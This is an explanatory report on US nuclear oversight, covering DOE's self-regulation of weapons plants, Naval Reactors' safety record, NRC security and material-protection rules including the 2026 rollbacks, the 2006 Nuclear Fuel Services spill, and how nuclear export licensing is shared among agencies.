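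The Board has also had trouble getting information. In the summer of 2026, its chair wrote to Congress that the Board could not get unredacted reports from top officials, schedules of highly hazardous work, or access to operational databases (Neugeboren 2026, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*). Without the schedules, inspectors may not know when to watch the most dangerous jobs. The Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026) presents these refusals and the missing nominations as part of a wider retreat from safety oversight while DOE tries to make more weapons. The association criticizes US nuclear weapons policy, but the Board's letter supports this account of the refusals.

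DOE has been loosening its internal rules at the same time. On August 13, 2026, it announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 directives and canceled four others. The department says it wants to judge contractors by their performance instead of their compliance with procedures. This could remove paperwork that does little to improve safety. But DOE can change most of its orders without the public notice and comment that the NRC needs to change a regulation, so outsiders have had little chance to check which protections it removed. In a letter released by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) in November, lawmakers said the changes ended standardized reporting of accidents and injuries. They asked DOE's acting inspector general to find out whether contractors had written any of the new rules themselves.

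## Naval Reactors and its exemption from NRC licensing

Naval Reactors, the joint Navy and DOE office that designs, operates and regulates the reactors of US warships, is exempt from NRC licensing. Like the weapons plants after 1974, it regulates itself, but its safety record is far better than theirs. It is the best example for anyone who thinks an agency can be trusted to regulate itself. At the end of 2025 the Navy had 69 nuclear submarines, 12 nuclear aircraft carriers and three moored training ships.

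### The legal basis

In section 104(d) of the 1974 Act, the U.S. Congress transferred the AEC's Division of Naval Reactors to ERDA by name, and the division passed to DOE three years later. Congress did not have to write a new exemption from licensing, because the Atomic Energy Act already excluded the agency's contractors and any reactor that the president had authorized for military use. (The private plants that make the Navy's reactor fuel do need an NRC license.)

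The 1974 Act did not describe how Naval Reactors should work. The office's practices had developed under Hyman Rickover, a naval officer who arranged in 1949 for the Navy and the AEC to develop submarine reactors together and ran the program for more than 33 years. When Rickover retired in 1982, President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344, effective February 1. Its stated purpose was "preserving the basic structure, policies, and practices" of the program, so it mostly put an existing arrangement in writing.

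Congress gave the order the force of law in 1984. Its provisions now "remain in force until changed by law", so a president cannot revoke them alone. In December 2025, Congress moved this rule from Title 50 of the U.S. Code to section 6102 of Title 10 (U.S. Code, *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*, 2025). When Congress created the NNSA, it made the director of Naval Reactors a deputy administrator of the new agency but kept the order in effect under the U.S. Code section *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors*.

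### One director for two departments

The order requires the Navy and DOE each to have a naval reactors unit, with one director heading both. The president must approve the appointment, which lasts eight years. The secretaries of energy and the Navy must both agree to shorten or extend the term. Within the Navy, the director reports to the chief of naval operations. Within DOE, the director reports to the secretary through the head of the NNSA, and can also go to the secretary directly.

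The director's eight-year term is long for the US military, where senior officers usually change jobs every two or three years, so a director is more likely to still be in office when the results of a decision become clear. Politics can still affect the post. Defense Daily's *Houston Confirmed By Senate To Lead Naval Reactors* reports that the current director, Admiral William Houston, waited about six months for confirmation after his nomination, while one senator was blocking all military promotions over an unrelated policy.

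The director supervises the design, construction, testing, operation, refueling and disposal of the Navy's reactors. The order also makes the director responsible for "prescribing and enforcing" the safety and radiation standards that protect crews, workers and the public. The table compares this arrangement with those for commercial power plants and nuclear weapons plants.

| | Commercial power plant | Navy warship | DOE weapons plant |
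|---|---|---|---|
| Who designs it | Private companies | Naval Reactors and its laboratories | DOE and its contractors |
| Who operates it | A power company | A Navy crew trained by Naval Reactors | A contractor |
| Who sets and enforces the safety rules | The NRC | Naval Reactors | DOE |
| Who reviews it from outside | The NRC, whose approval the company needs | The NRC, if Naval Reactors asks | The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which can only advise |

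Naval Reactors headquarters staff make all the major technical decisions, including those on purchasing, maintenance and training, according to the Department of Energy's *Powering the Navy*. Contractors run the program's two main laboratories, Bettis in Pennsylvania and Knolls in New York, but the program employs enough engineers to check their work. In 1991 it had about 300 engineers reviewing reactor designs and modifications.

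Naval Reactors also controls who operates the reactors. Admiral William Houston told the Senate that he personally interviews hundreds of officer candidates, as Rickover did (Houston, 2026, *Statement of Admiral William Houston*). Officers and enlisted sailors spend 24 weeks at Nuclear Power School and another 24 weeks learning on a working reactor, then must qualify again on their own ship. Officers must pass a headquarters examination to become engineering officers, and future captains take a further course at headquarters.

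The program's inspectors work outside the chain of command of the people they inspect. Each shipyard that handles naval reactors has a resident representative who reports to the director, and neither the head of the shipyard nor a ship's captain has authority over that representative. At least one assistant checks radiation controls full-time, in the shipyard and aboard nuclear ships. The laboratories and training reactors have similar field offices. When GAO (1991) examined the program, field office staff visited two of the Knolls training reactors each week for three hours at a time, sometimes without warning.

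Workers have to report even very small mistakes. In one case GAO reviewed, a worker had entered a reactor compartment without a pocket radiation meter. The worker was wearing the main radiation badge, which showed no exposure, but the contractor still filed an incident report. As performance improves, the program widens its definition of an incident to include smaller errors, so the number of incidents is a poor measure of how safety changes over time.

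Naval Reactors is much like an outside regulator for captains, shipyards and contractors, because it can hold up their work and does not answer to them. The conflict of interest is at headquarters, which approves its own designs and has to balance their safety against speed, quietness and cost.

### The safety record

Naval Reactors, formally the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, reported that by October 2019 the Navy's reactors had run for more than 7,100 reactor-years without a reactor accident (Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, 2020). A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. The program was then operating 98 reactors, about as many as the entire U.S. nuclear power industry.

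This is an excellent record, but it does not establish that naval reactors are safer than licensed ones. If the true risk were one serious accident per 2,400 reactor-years, the Navy would still have had about a 5 percent chance of having none so far. Commercial plants under the NRC have also run for thousands of reactor-years, with one core melt, at Three Mile Island. Naval reactors are also much smaller, which makes them easier to cool after a shutdown and means they contain less radioactive material that could escape.

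The count also leaves out two lost submarines. USS *Thresher* sank off New England in April 1963, and USS *Scorpion* sank southwest of the Azores in May 1968. The program classes neither loss as a reactor accident. But according to the Navy's inquiry into *Thresher*, a pipe probably failed and let in seawater, and the reactor then shut down, leaving the submarine without the power to reach the surface. If so, a shutdown designed to protect the reactor contributed to the loss of the submarine and its crew.

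Radiation exposure in the naval program is very low. *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026) reports a combined dose of 340 rem for all shipyard workers and sailors in 2025. This was about 2 percent of the total in 1966, the peak year, although the Navy now has 17 percent more nuclear ships. The average dose was 0.009 rem for shipyard workers and 0.006 rem for sailors, while the average American receives about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources. The program adopted a limit of 5 rem a year in 1967, 27 years before it became the federal limit, and nobody has received more than 2 rem in a year since 1979.

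Releases into the water are also small. Since 1971, all the Navy's nuclear ships and bases together have released less than 0.002 curie of long-lived gamma radioactivity a year within 12 miles of shore, according to Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender (2026), in *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships*. The seawater displaced by a single submarine naturally contains more radioactivity than that. Ships release up to 0.4 curie a year farther out. These figures exclude tritium and carbon-14, which the program reports separately as less than 200 curies of tritium and less than 100 curies of carbon-14 a year. The program considers both amounts too small to matter compared with those that occur naturally. A single commercial power station releases more tritium.

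The program's record is worse on land. Until the 1970s, the laboratories buried chemical waste in landfills. GAO found a solvent in the groundwater at Bettis at levels above drinking water standards, though nobody was drinking the water. Houston puts the program's environmental liabilities at about $7 billion, less than 2 percent of DOE's total.

Almost all of these numbers come from the program itself, which also decides what to count. Its report on radiation exposure lists 1,902 injury claims, of which 73 succeeded. Since 2023, the program has left new veterans' claims out of the table. According to a footnote, veterans filed 1,640 claims in 2025 alone, and the Department of Veterans Affairs granted 128. The Navy considers all of these awards unjustified. It may well be right about most of them, since 89 percent of the lifetime doses were below 1 rem. But an outside regulator would have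 had less reason to leave the veterans' claims out of the table.

University researchers provide a partly independent check on health effects. A New York University study followed 85,498 enlisted submariners and found 584 cancer deaths, compared with 685 expected among other people of the same ages. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the Navy picks healthy people for submarines. One study of a limited population, cited by Mueller and colleagues, found a slight rise in leukemia risk with radiation dose.

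### Reviews by GAO and the NRC

GAO has looked into complaints about the program at least twice. In 1979 and 1980, two former instructors made 17 allegations about a training reactor in Windsor, Connecticut, including leaking valves and exposure to asbestos. GAO (1980) found that five of the allegations involved broken procedures, one of which could have seriously injured someone, but that nobody had been exposed to radiation. It qualified its findings because it had arrived about a year after the events and had to rely on the facility's own records and staff.

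The 1991 review was much more thorough. After workers and others made allegations about Knolls, GAO spent more than a year examining the two laboratories and their training reactors. It wrote to over 4,000 employees and subcontractors at Knolls, inviting them to contact its Albany office outside working hours. Its staff read more than 1,700 of about 12,000 incident reports, took their own air samples, and had a nuclear engineer study the reactor designs. They found no accident that had damaged reactor fuel and no basis for the allegations of unsafe conditions. The worst failure they found was in 1986, when sailors removing asbestos at a New York site worked for three months in air with asbestos levels above federal limits.

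GAO also found that secrecy had made the public more suspicious. It saw no sign that the program classified documents to hide problems. But it questioned the classification of 11 documents, and the program's reviewers agreed that six should not have been secret. One classified incident report GAO noticed described an employee getting a mild electric shock from a vending machine.

The NRC has reviewed Naval Reactors' reactor designs at the program's request. The NRC objected that one training reactor could release too much radiation in an accident, and Naval Reactors modified it. Another, in Idaho, did not directly meet the NRC's rules on how far a reactor should be from the public, but the NRC accepted it because almost nobody lived nearby and the emergency plans were adequate. These cases suggest that the reviews were more than a formality.

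Naval Reactors has continued to consult the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. In October 2012, the committee's chairman thanked the program for arranging visits to a naval base and a shipyard while the committee reviewed the design of the carrier *Gerald R. Ford* (Armijo 2012). Members also watched control room drills aboard another carrier for the review, according to a letter published by the NRC.

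But the program chooses when to ask the NRC for a review and does not need its approval to run a reactor. It is also exempt from review by the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. State and federal environmental agencies inspect its laboratories, mainly for pollution. Much of the other outside evidence is old. The Environmental Protection Agency's latest reports on harbors date from 2005, and the program's 2026 report on radiation exposure cites outside reviews from 1983 and 1991. GAO's 1991 review did not cover ships at sea.

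### Does its success prove that self-regulation works?

Naval Reactors has both developed reactors and regulated them well for more than 70 years, under the AEC, ERDA and DOE. This disproves the strongest version of the case for separation, which is that an agency that develops a technology cannot also regulate it well.

Its supporters give several reasons. Ronald O'Rourke of the Congressional Research Service told a House committee in 2014 that the program had a clear mission, a high-ranking director with a long term, and staff who fully understood the technology they bought. Rickover argued that an organization needs one identifiable person to hold responsible when something goes wrong. At the NRC, by contrast, the warning from Davis-Besse took well over a year to reach any of the five commissioners. Naval Reactors designs the plants, trains the crews and reads the incident reports, so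 it can order every ship to apply a lesson learned on one. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report had favored combining control and development for a similar reason.

One reply is that the program's only customer, the Navy, has its own reasons to want safe reactors. A submarine crew lives beside the reactor and needs it for power, air and water, and an accident could lead foreign governments to close their ports to American nuclear ships. At Rocky Flats, by contrast, careless waste disposal did little to slow the production of plutonium pits, and much of the harm fell on people outside the plant. Power companies are in between, since they lose a great deal of money if they wreck a reactor but also lose money each day it is shut down for repairs.

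Naval Reactors also has an easier technical job than the NRC. It tried a reactor cooled by liquid metal in the submarine *Seawolf* in 1957, then settled on pressurized water for every later warship. The current nuclear fleet has only seven classes of ship, so engineers can study a few designs for decades. The NRC had to license plants that differed from one utility to the next, and companies are now proposing many new kinds of reactor.

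Money also helps. GAO's *Nuclear-powered ships* reports that at Puget Sound Naval Shipyard in fiscal 1991, a day of nuclear labor cost 25 percent more than other labor, and overhead cost about 60 percent more. GAO attributed this to complex work and specially trained workers. The Navy could pay these costs because Congress valued the ships, and Houston thanked Congress in 2026 for its "historically strong support". A private company would have to recover such costs from customers who could buy electricity elsewhere.

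Secrecy also weakens the argument because it makes the record harder to check. The law restricts even unclassified details of naval reactors. GAO had full access in 1991 and largely confirmed the program's account of itself. That is good evidence that the program reported its figures honestly at the time, but nobody outside the government can repeat the review.

The weapons plants are the most serious problem for the argument, because they show that self-regulation was compatible with both very good and very bad results. Like Naval Reactors, they were part of DOE and not subject to NRC licensing. Yet GAO told the Senate in 1987 that it had issued more than 20 reports on DOE's nuclear defense complex over several years, describing a variety of unresolved safety and environmental problems. When GAO (1991) testified about Naval Reactors, its witness called it a pleasure to discuss "a positive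 program in DOE".

Defenders of Naval Reactors can reasonably say that this makes management more important than the choice of regulator. DOE could have given its weapons plants a long-serving technical director and inspectors who did not answer to production managers, without involving the NRC. But an agency cannot count on good management, and an outside regulator is most useful when management is bad. Even Rickover's career showed the danger of giving one person so much authority. In 1985, after he had retired, the secretary of the Navy censured him for having accepted gifts from General Dynamics, which built submarines under his supervision. As far as outsiders can tell, the program has never had a director who neglected safety, so its record is weak evidence of how well its internal checks would work under one.

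## How the NRC regulates security and guards weapons-usable material

The NRC, a civilian regulator, kept a security mission after the 1974 breakup. It must ensure that its licensees can protect power plants from sabotage and bomb material from theft. These licensees include the private companies that make the Navy's reactor fuel. Their plants work with weapons-grade uranium, and the NRC decides how well the companies must guard it.

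### Plutonium theft and section 204

The Senate committee that rewrote the reorganization bill worried most about plutonium. Power plants were due to start using recycled plutonium as fuel in 1977, and Congress expected American reactors to produce 600,000 pounds of plutonium a year by 2000. The AEC conceded that skilled terrorists might be able to make a bomb from 44 pounds, and the committee heard testimony that half that amount would be enough. General E. B. Giller, who headed the AEC's weapons programs, testified that some time after 1980 private companies would hold more plutonium than the government, even counting the plutonium in its weapons.

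The AEC was poorly prepared for this. The internal study that had condemned its safeguards attributed the problems partly to regulators paying more attention to reactor safety. The safeguards staff were scattered among three parts of the regulatory division.

Congress adopted only part of the committee's plan for a separate safeguards bureau. Section 204 of the 1974 Act created an Office of Nuclear Material Safety and Safeguards, which handles both accidents and theft at plants that process nuclear material. The office had to test how licensees accounted for their material and to plan with ERDA for threats, thefts and sabotage. Congress made the NRC's reactor office responsible for reactor security. Since ERDA still handled safeguards at its own sites, two agencies would set the rules for guarding the same kinds of material.

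Section 204 also required the NRC to study whether it should have its own security agency. The Senate committee had in mind a federal force that might take over some or all guard duties at private plants. The NRC completed the study in 1976 and advised against such a force, reasoning that private guards could do the job just as well if properly trained. Guards at a licensed plant still work for its owner or a contractor, under rules that the NRC writes and enforces.

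The plutonium industry that worried the committee never developed. In 1977 President Carter postponed commercial reprocessing, which recovers plutonium from spent fuel. American power plants still run almost entirely on uranium. The most dangerous privately held material turned out to be highly enriched uranium for the Navy.

### Categories of nuclear material

The NRC requires more protection for material that would be more useful to a bomb maker. It applies its strictest rules to large amounts of "strategic" special nuclear material, which means plutonium, uranium-233, and uranium enriched to 20 percent or more. A licensee adds up its holdings with this formula:

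grams = (grams of uranium-235) + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)

If the total is 5,000 or more, the licensee has a formula quantity, which the NRC's *Formula quantity* also calls a Category I quantity. Suppose a plant has 3 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and 1 kilogram of plutonium. The uranium counts as 3,000 grams and the plutonium as 2.5 × 1,000, or 2,500. The total of 5,500 puts the plant in Category I, although neither material would have done so alone.

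The formula counts only the uranium-235, not the uranium-238 mixed with it. The table gives the thresholds for plants that hold a single type of material.

| Category | Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more | Plutonium | Uranium-235 in less enriched uranium |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 5 kg or more | 2 kg or more | Never |
| II | More than 1 kg | More than 500 g | 10 kg or more, if enriched to at least 10% |
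| III | More than 15 g | More than 15 g | More than 1 kg if enriched to at least 10%, or 10 kg or more if enriched to less |

The International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that a first bomb would take about 8 kilograms of plutonium, four times the Category I threshold. The strictest rules therefore apply well before a plant has enough for a weapon.

### Accounting for material and defending it

Rules in the eCFR require anyone licensed to hold even one gram of special nuclear material to keep records and report on it. Plants with large amounts also take regular inventories. If a plant started with 100 kilograms of uranium-235, received 40 and shipped 35, it should have 105. If its staff can find only 104.6, they have to explain the other 0.4. Someone may have stolen it, it may be stuck in the pipes, or the measurements may be slightly off. Accounting can reveal a theft only after it has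 happened, and thefts of very small amounts may fall within the measurement error, so the plant also needs barriers and guards.

The NRC defines a design basis threat, the attack that a facility's security must be able to defeat. It has one for sabotage, which applies to power reactors and Category I plants, and another for theft, which applies to Category I plants. The public versions, in the eCFR's *Purpose and scope*, are almost identical. In both, the attackers are well trained and willing to die. They have silenced automatic weapons, explosives, and help from an insider. They may come in several groups, through several entrances, and combine the assault with a truck bomb or a boat bomb. Licensees also have to defend against cyber attacks.

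The NRC keeps the number of attackers and their exact weapons in restricted documents. According to the NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), it can revise these details without changing the public rule, as long as they still fit the rule's wording. The NRC can therefore respond quickly to new intelligence, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has made the standard tougher or weaker.

Each licensee writes a security plan to defeat this threat. Sensors and cameras must detect intruders, and barriers must delay them until armed guards can stop them. In a mock attack, which the NRC calls a force-on-force exercise, a team with simulated weapons tries to reach a target, such as equipment that cools the reactor. The NRC has run these exercises at power plants since 1991, according to the American Nuclear Society's news report *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*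 (2026).

The NRC also controls who can enter a plant and who can read about its defenses. At a power plant, workers who enter sensitive areas without an escort must pass a background check and a psychological assessment. Workers and facilities that handle Restricted Data or other classified information need a government security clearance. The NRC usually treats security plans as "safeguards information", an unclassified category protected under the Atomic Energy Act. People can read these plans only if they pass a background check and need the information for their work.

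### Where a licensee's duty ends

A reactor's owner does not have to protect it against attack by an "enemy of the United States", whether a foreign government or another person. The AEC adopted this rule in 1967, and it is now section 50.13 of the NRC's regulations. Paul Siegel, who opposed the planned Turkey Point reactors in southern Florida, argued that the AEC had to consider an attack from Cuba. In *Siegel v. AEC* (1968), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the rule. It found that Congress had not meant to make power companies build their plants to survive enemy attack, which was a job for the armed forces.

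This line is easy to draw for missiles and bombers but harder for a dozen armed men, who might be criminals, terrorists or foreign agents. In practice the NRC considers what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to defeat. In a letter to Congress, its chairman, Dale Klein, described the design basis threat as the largest threat that private facilities must be able to defend against (NRC 2007). The NRC leaves anything larger to the federal government, working with state and local authorities.

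The industry's budget could bias the NRC's view of what is reasonable. In 2006 GAO found that the way the NRC defined the threat power plants must defend against gave the appearance that the agency had based changes on what the industry considered feasible. GAO recommended that the NRC remove that appearance, so that the standard would clearly rest on an assessment of the terrorist threat.

### Changes after September 2001

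The NRC reviewed its security rules after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and on April 29, 2003 it ordered power plants and Category I plants to prepare for a stronger enemy. They had to add guards, patrols and barriers, check vehicles farther from their buildings, and screen employees more thoroughly.

Congress then required the NRC, in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, to put a new threat into its regulations. The act listed 12 factors for the NRC to consider, including suicide attacks, large coordinated teams, insiders, large explosives, and threats from the air and water. The NRC received 919 comments on its proposal. Some argued that plants should have to defeat at least 19 attackers, the number of hijackers in 2001. The NRC disagreed, pointing out that an official US terrorism report had described four separate but coordinated hijackings.

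An activist group, the Committee to Bridge the Gap, wanted shields around reactors to stop a jumbo jet. The NRC thought airports and airlines were better placed to prevent such an attack and left aircraft out of the final rule in 2007. The rule did add multiple groups of attackers, boat bombs and cyber attacks. Congress had required the NRC to consider the 12 factors, but the NRC could reject any of them.

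The 2005 Act also required mock attacks at least once every three years at the types of facility the NRC chose, and required the NRC to limit conflicts of interest that might affect the results. Another provision let the NRC authorize guards to carry heavier weapons, including machine guns, despite state laws against them. In 2007 the NRC expected to write the weapons rules within one to two years, but it didn't issue them until March 2023.

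### The spill at Nuclear Fuel Services

Nuclear Fuel Services, in Erwin, Tennessee, is one of the two private plants that process highly enriched uranium for the Navy. On March 6, 2006, about 35 liters of highly enriched uranium solution leaked there. Workers discovered the leak when they saw yellow liquid running under a door into a hallway.

The plant normally keeps such solutions in narrow pipes and tanks, where too many neutrons escape for a chain reaction to continue. Fewer neutrons escape from a deeper or rounder pool. Some of the liquid collected in a sealed workspace called a glovebox, and some spread across the floor near an open elevator pit. No chain reaction started, but the NRC concluded that one could have started in either place and would probably have given at least one worker a dose high enough to cause serious illness or death.

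The public did not learn of the spill for more than a year, until an annual report to Congress disclosed it in the spring of 2007. In August 2004 the NRC had begun withholding nearly all its documents about the plant as "official use only", at the request of Naval Reactors, which did not want adversaries to learn about its fuel. The NRC classed the spill as an abnormal occurrence, and the 1974 Act required the agency to publish basic facts about such events within 15 days, as far as reasonably possible.

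The secrecy also kept residents from using a legal right. In February 2007 the NRC issued an order settling several violations at the plant, under which the company agreed to an outside review of its safety culture. Residents could have requested a hearing on the order, but the NRC had not told them it existed.

In July 2007, John Dingell and Bart Stupak, two leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, protested the NRC's blanket policy of withholding documents. The NRC ended the policy, reviewed the withheld documents, and released those without sensitive details. It also published the order and gave residents another chance to request a hearing.

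Naval Reactors had good reason to keep its fuel designs secret. But the NRC could have told people in Erwin that uranium had leaked and that workers had been in danger without helping anyone steal uranium or copy the fuel. The NRC made this mistake despite its independence from the weapons program, because it deferred to a military customer about what the public should know.

### The same material under two agencies

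DOE guards the same kind of uranium at its own sites. In 2007 GAO compared how DOE and the NRC protected Category I material, in a classified report and then a short public summary. According to POGO's *GAO Report*, the summary was delayed because the agencies took six months to agree on a public version. The table shows the main differences that GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007) describes.

| | Private plants under the NRC | DOE sites |
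|---|---|---|
| Design basis threat in use in 2007 | Issued in 2003 | Issued in 2005 |
| Important influence on it | What private guards could reasonably be expected to defeat | A 2003 government assessment called the Postulated Threat |
| Guards' powers | Less legal authority to use heavy weapons and deadly force | Authority to use automatic weapons, and deadly force to protect the material |
| Testing | Adopting computer models and a new program of mock attacks | Better developed models and mock attacks |

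GAO did not publish the size of the gap. *U.S. Nuclear Sites Lack Security, GAO Confirms*, an opinion article in The Hill about POGO's findings, puts the combined storage limit of the plants in Erwin, Tennessee, and Lynchburg, Virginia, at 50 metric tons of highly enriched uranium, enough for thousands of weapons. It also reports that the plants prepared for about half as many attackers as DOE's weapons sites did, and for attackers with far less lethal weapons. Outsiders cannot check this comparison because the numbers of attackers are secret.

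GAO recommended a single design basis threat for both agencies' Category I sites, but neither agency agreed. Klein argued in his reply that the sites held different types and quantities of material, some much more attractive to terrorists, and that protection should depend on what terrorists could do with it (NRC). He also objected to GAO's reliance on the Postulated Threat. GAO attributed it to the intelligence community, mainly the Defense Intelligence Agency, while Klein called it a Defense Department document that did not represent the whole community's view.

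Klein's first argument has some merit, because a thief who stole a finished plutonium pit would have much less work to do to make a bomb than one who stole uranium solution. But the NRC's own formula counts a gram of uranium-235 the same whether it is in metal or liquid, and GAO replied that every site in the comparison had significant quantities of Category I material. The limits of private guards are a good reason for the government to help defend these plants, but not to plan for a weaker attack, since terrorists could choose whichever site was easier to rob.

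The agencies agreed to cooperate on mock attacks and computer models. Klein reported that state governments had given both private plants greater powers while the plants waited for the federal weapons rules. GAO had found a similar gap 30 years earlier, when ERDA's physical security was stronger than NRC licensees'.

The two agencies also treated research reactors differently. In a 2008 report, GAO found that the NRC still based reactor security largely on rules from before September 2001, while DOE had used its design basis threat to set requirements for its own reactors. GAO wanted the NRC to reassess the consequences of an attack, using a wider range of expert opinion. DOE generally accepted the report's findings, but the NRC disputed several of them.

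### Security rules since 2025

The NRC has been relaxing many of its security rules since May 2025, when President Trump ordered it to reduce "unnecessary burdens" on reactor owners and respond to "credible risks". Nuclear News' *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the NRC dropped three planned rules on security for spent fuel and a waste repository, partly because of the order.

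On April 3, 2026, the commissioners voted to change how they inspect security at power plants. The NRC expects the new inspections to take about half the resources of the old ones. By 2028 it will stop leading mock attacks and instead watch one that the plant's owner runs. ANS reports that the NRC's staff had recommended two exercises rather than one. A company that runs its own test has a reason to make it easy, so the test's difficulty will depend largely on how much the NRC's observers can influence the plan of attack.

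In June the NRC proposed a much larger rewrite, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026). For power plants, the main changes would be:

- Owners would no longer need at least ten armed responders. They could rely entirely on the police or other outside forces if the commissioners approved.
- Each guard would have to take part in a full mock attack once every three years instead of every year.
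- An owner could avoid most of the physical security rules by showing that no attack within the design basis threat could cause a large release of radiation, even if nobody intervened.
- Regulations would require "reasonable assurance" of security instead of "high assurance". The commissioners decided in 2016 that the two meant the same in practice.

The NRC estimates that the full proposal would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how it discounts future savings. Nearly all of the savings would go to the industry. In an NRC press release, Chairman Ho Nieh defended the changes by arguing that the existing rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". This fairly describes some of them. For example, licensees can now store safeguards information only on computers with no network connection, and the proposal would let approved staff view it over a secure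 network.

The proposal would also cut security training exercises at Category I plants from four a year to no more than three. But it would strengthen protection for Category II material. The current Category II rules date from 1979, and the NRC did not issue new security orders for such material after 2001 because only research reactors then had it. Several companies now want to run new power reactors on uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent, which can put a fuel plant in Category II. The new rules would require these plants to detect a theft promptly and to delay thieves trying to carry off a large amount.

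The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) welcomes the stronger theft rules for some fuels but condemns the changes for power plants, which it calls an attempt to save their owners money. The NRC had planned to publish the final security rule on November 23, 2026, according to a schedule from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025). The security rule was still pending in late October, when the NRC finalized its first major reactor rule under Trump's order. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) reports that the reactor rule lets companies use test results from DOE and military reactors when they apply for a commercial license.

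## How nuclear export licenses are shared among agencies

The NRC decides how its licensees must guard nuclear material in the United States, but it does not decide alone whether that material can be exported. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, it cannot license the export of a reactor or fuel until the State Department has given it the executive branch's view. If the NRC then finds that the export does not meet the legal conditions, the president can still authorize it, subject to review by Congress.

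### India's test and the 1978 Act

On May 18, 1974, India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use both the reactor and the heavy water for peaceful purposes, and it argued that the explosion was peaceful and so kept the promise. International inspectors had no right to check the reactor.

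Congress was already working to break up the AEC, which licensed exports as well as domestic plants. The 1974 Act moved both kinds of licensing to the NRC. The new agency had little guidance on exports beyond a general standard that they must not be "inimical to the common defense and security". In 1976 three groups, including the Natural Resources Defense Council, asked the NRC to hold a hearing on fuel for an Indian power station. They pointed out that India had not ruled out further explosions and had not opened all its nuclear facilities to inspection.

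The 1978 Act, which became law on March 10, added specific conditions that a buyer had to meet. Choosing which countries should receive nuclear fuel is largely foreign policy, but Congress left licensing with the NRC instead of giving it to the State Department because it did not fully trust the executive branch. In the Senate debate, Charles Percy called for "a strong independent check" and warned that executive agencies might overlook the spread of weapons while pursuing their own interests. The Energy Department, for example, sold enrichment services to foreign power companies.

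The commissioners disagreed about how much expertise the NRC added. In answers to Senator John Glenn in September 1980, the NRC reported that John Ahearne and Joseph Hendrie thought its knowledge was generally similar to that of the executive agencies, which had many more specialists. Victor Gilinsky and Peter Bradford thought the NRC was better at judging foreign safeguards because it regulated safeguards at home. The NRC relied on the executive branch for intelligence about other countries.

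### The three export channels

The NRC handles only some nuclear exports. An American company that sells a reactor abroad may need approval from three agencies.

| Agency | What it controls | Main regulations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | Reactors, specially designed parts, and nuclear material | 10 CFR Part 110 | The reactor vessel and its fuel |
| Energy Department | Nuclear technology and assistance | 10 CFR Part 810 | Design data, or training for the buyer's engineers |
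| Commerce Department | Goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses | Commerce Control List, 15 CFR Part 774 | Precision machine tools |

An independent commission votes only in the first channel. The secretary of energy decides in the second, with the State Department's agreement and after consulting the NRC and other agencies. Commerce runs the third under its own licensing system, and in June 2026 it also applied its export controls to AI models.

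The Energy Department therefore develops nuclear technology and also decides who abroad may learn about it. This is a serious gap in the separation Congress made in 1974, because knowledge can be as useful to a bomb program as fuel. Indian engineers had relied partly on American training and published documents to learn how to separate plutonium.

One rule applies to all three channels. Since 2005, section 129 of the Atomic Energy Act has barred nearly all nuclear exports to countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless the president grants a waiver.

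### How a fuel shipment gets a license

Before an American company can send low-enriched fuel to a power company in a country without nuclear weapons, the two governments need a cooperation agreement under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, usually called a 123 agreement. The State Department negotiates it with the Energy Department's technical help and consent, and consults the NRC. The buyer's government must promise, among other things, not to use the exports for explosives or any military purpose, and not to transfer them or reprocess the fuel without American approval. The United States can demand the exports back if that government explodes a nuclear device.

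The president must find that the agreement does not create an unreasonable risk, then consult two committees of Congress for at least 30 days. The full Congress has another 60 days to review it. The agreement takes effect unless Congress passes a law against it, and it can cover many years of shipments.

For each shipment, the company or its agent applies to the NRC. The State Department collects the views of the Energy, Defense and Commerce departments and tells the NRC whether the executive branch thinks the export would harm American security. The NRC has to check six conditions in section 127, as the text in the NRC compilation sets them out:

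1. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) will inspect the exported material, earlier American exports under the same agreement, and any plutonium made from them.
2. Nobody will use any of this for a nuclear explosive, or for research on one.
3. The buyer will protect it adequately from theft and sabotage.
4. The buyer will not transfer it to another country without American approval.
5. The buyer will not reprocess it without American approval.
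6. If the export includes sensitive technology, the same conditions will apply to anything the buyer builds with it.

Section 128 adds a broader condition, known as full-scope safeguards. Countries without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA inspection of all their peaceful nuclear activities, including those with no American involvement. A country that opened an American-built power station to inspectors but kept a home-built reactor closed could meet the first condition of section 127 and still fail section 128.

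NRC staff handle most applications without a vote by the commissioners, and the NRC can make one finding for several similar shipments to the same country. If the executive branch opposes an export, the NRC must deny or return the application. If the executive branch supports the export but the NRC cannot make the required findings, the NRC must publish its reasons and send the application to the president, who can still approve the export.

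To overrule the NRC, the president has to find that withholding the export would be "seriously prejudicial" to American efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons, or would otherwise endanger national security. The law sets these deadlines:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The executive branch gives its view | 60 days after receiving the application, unless the State Department allows more time |
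| The NRC acts | 60 days after receiving that view, or it must explain the delay to the applicant |
| The president can act without waiting for the NRC | 120 days after the NRC receives that view, or later if the NRC has asked for more information or started public proceedings |
| Congress reviews the president's order | 60 days of continuous session |

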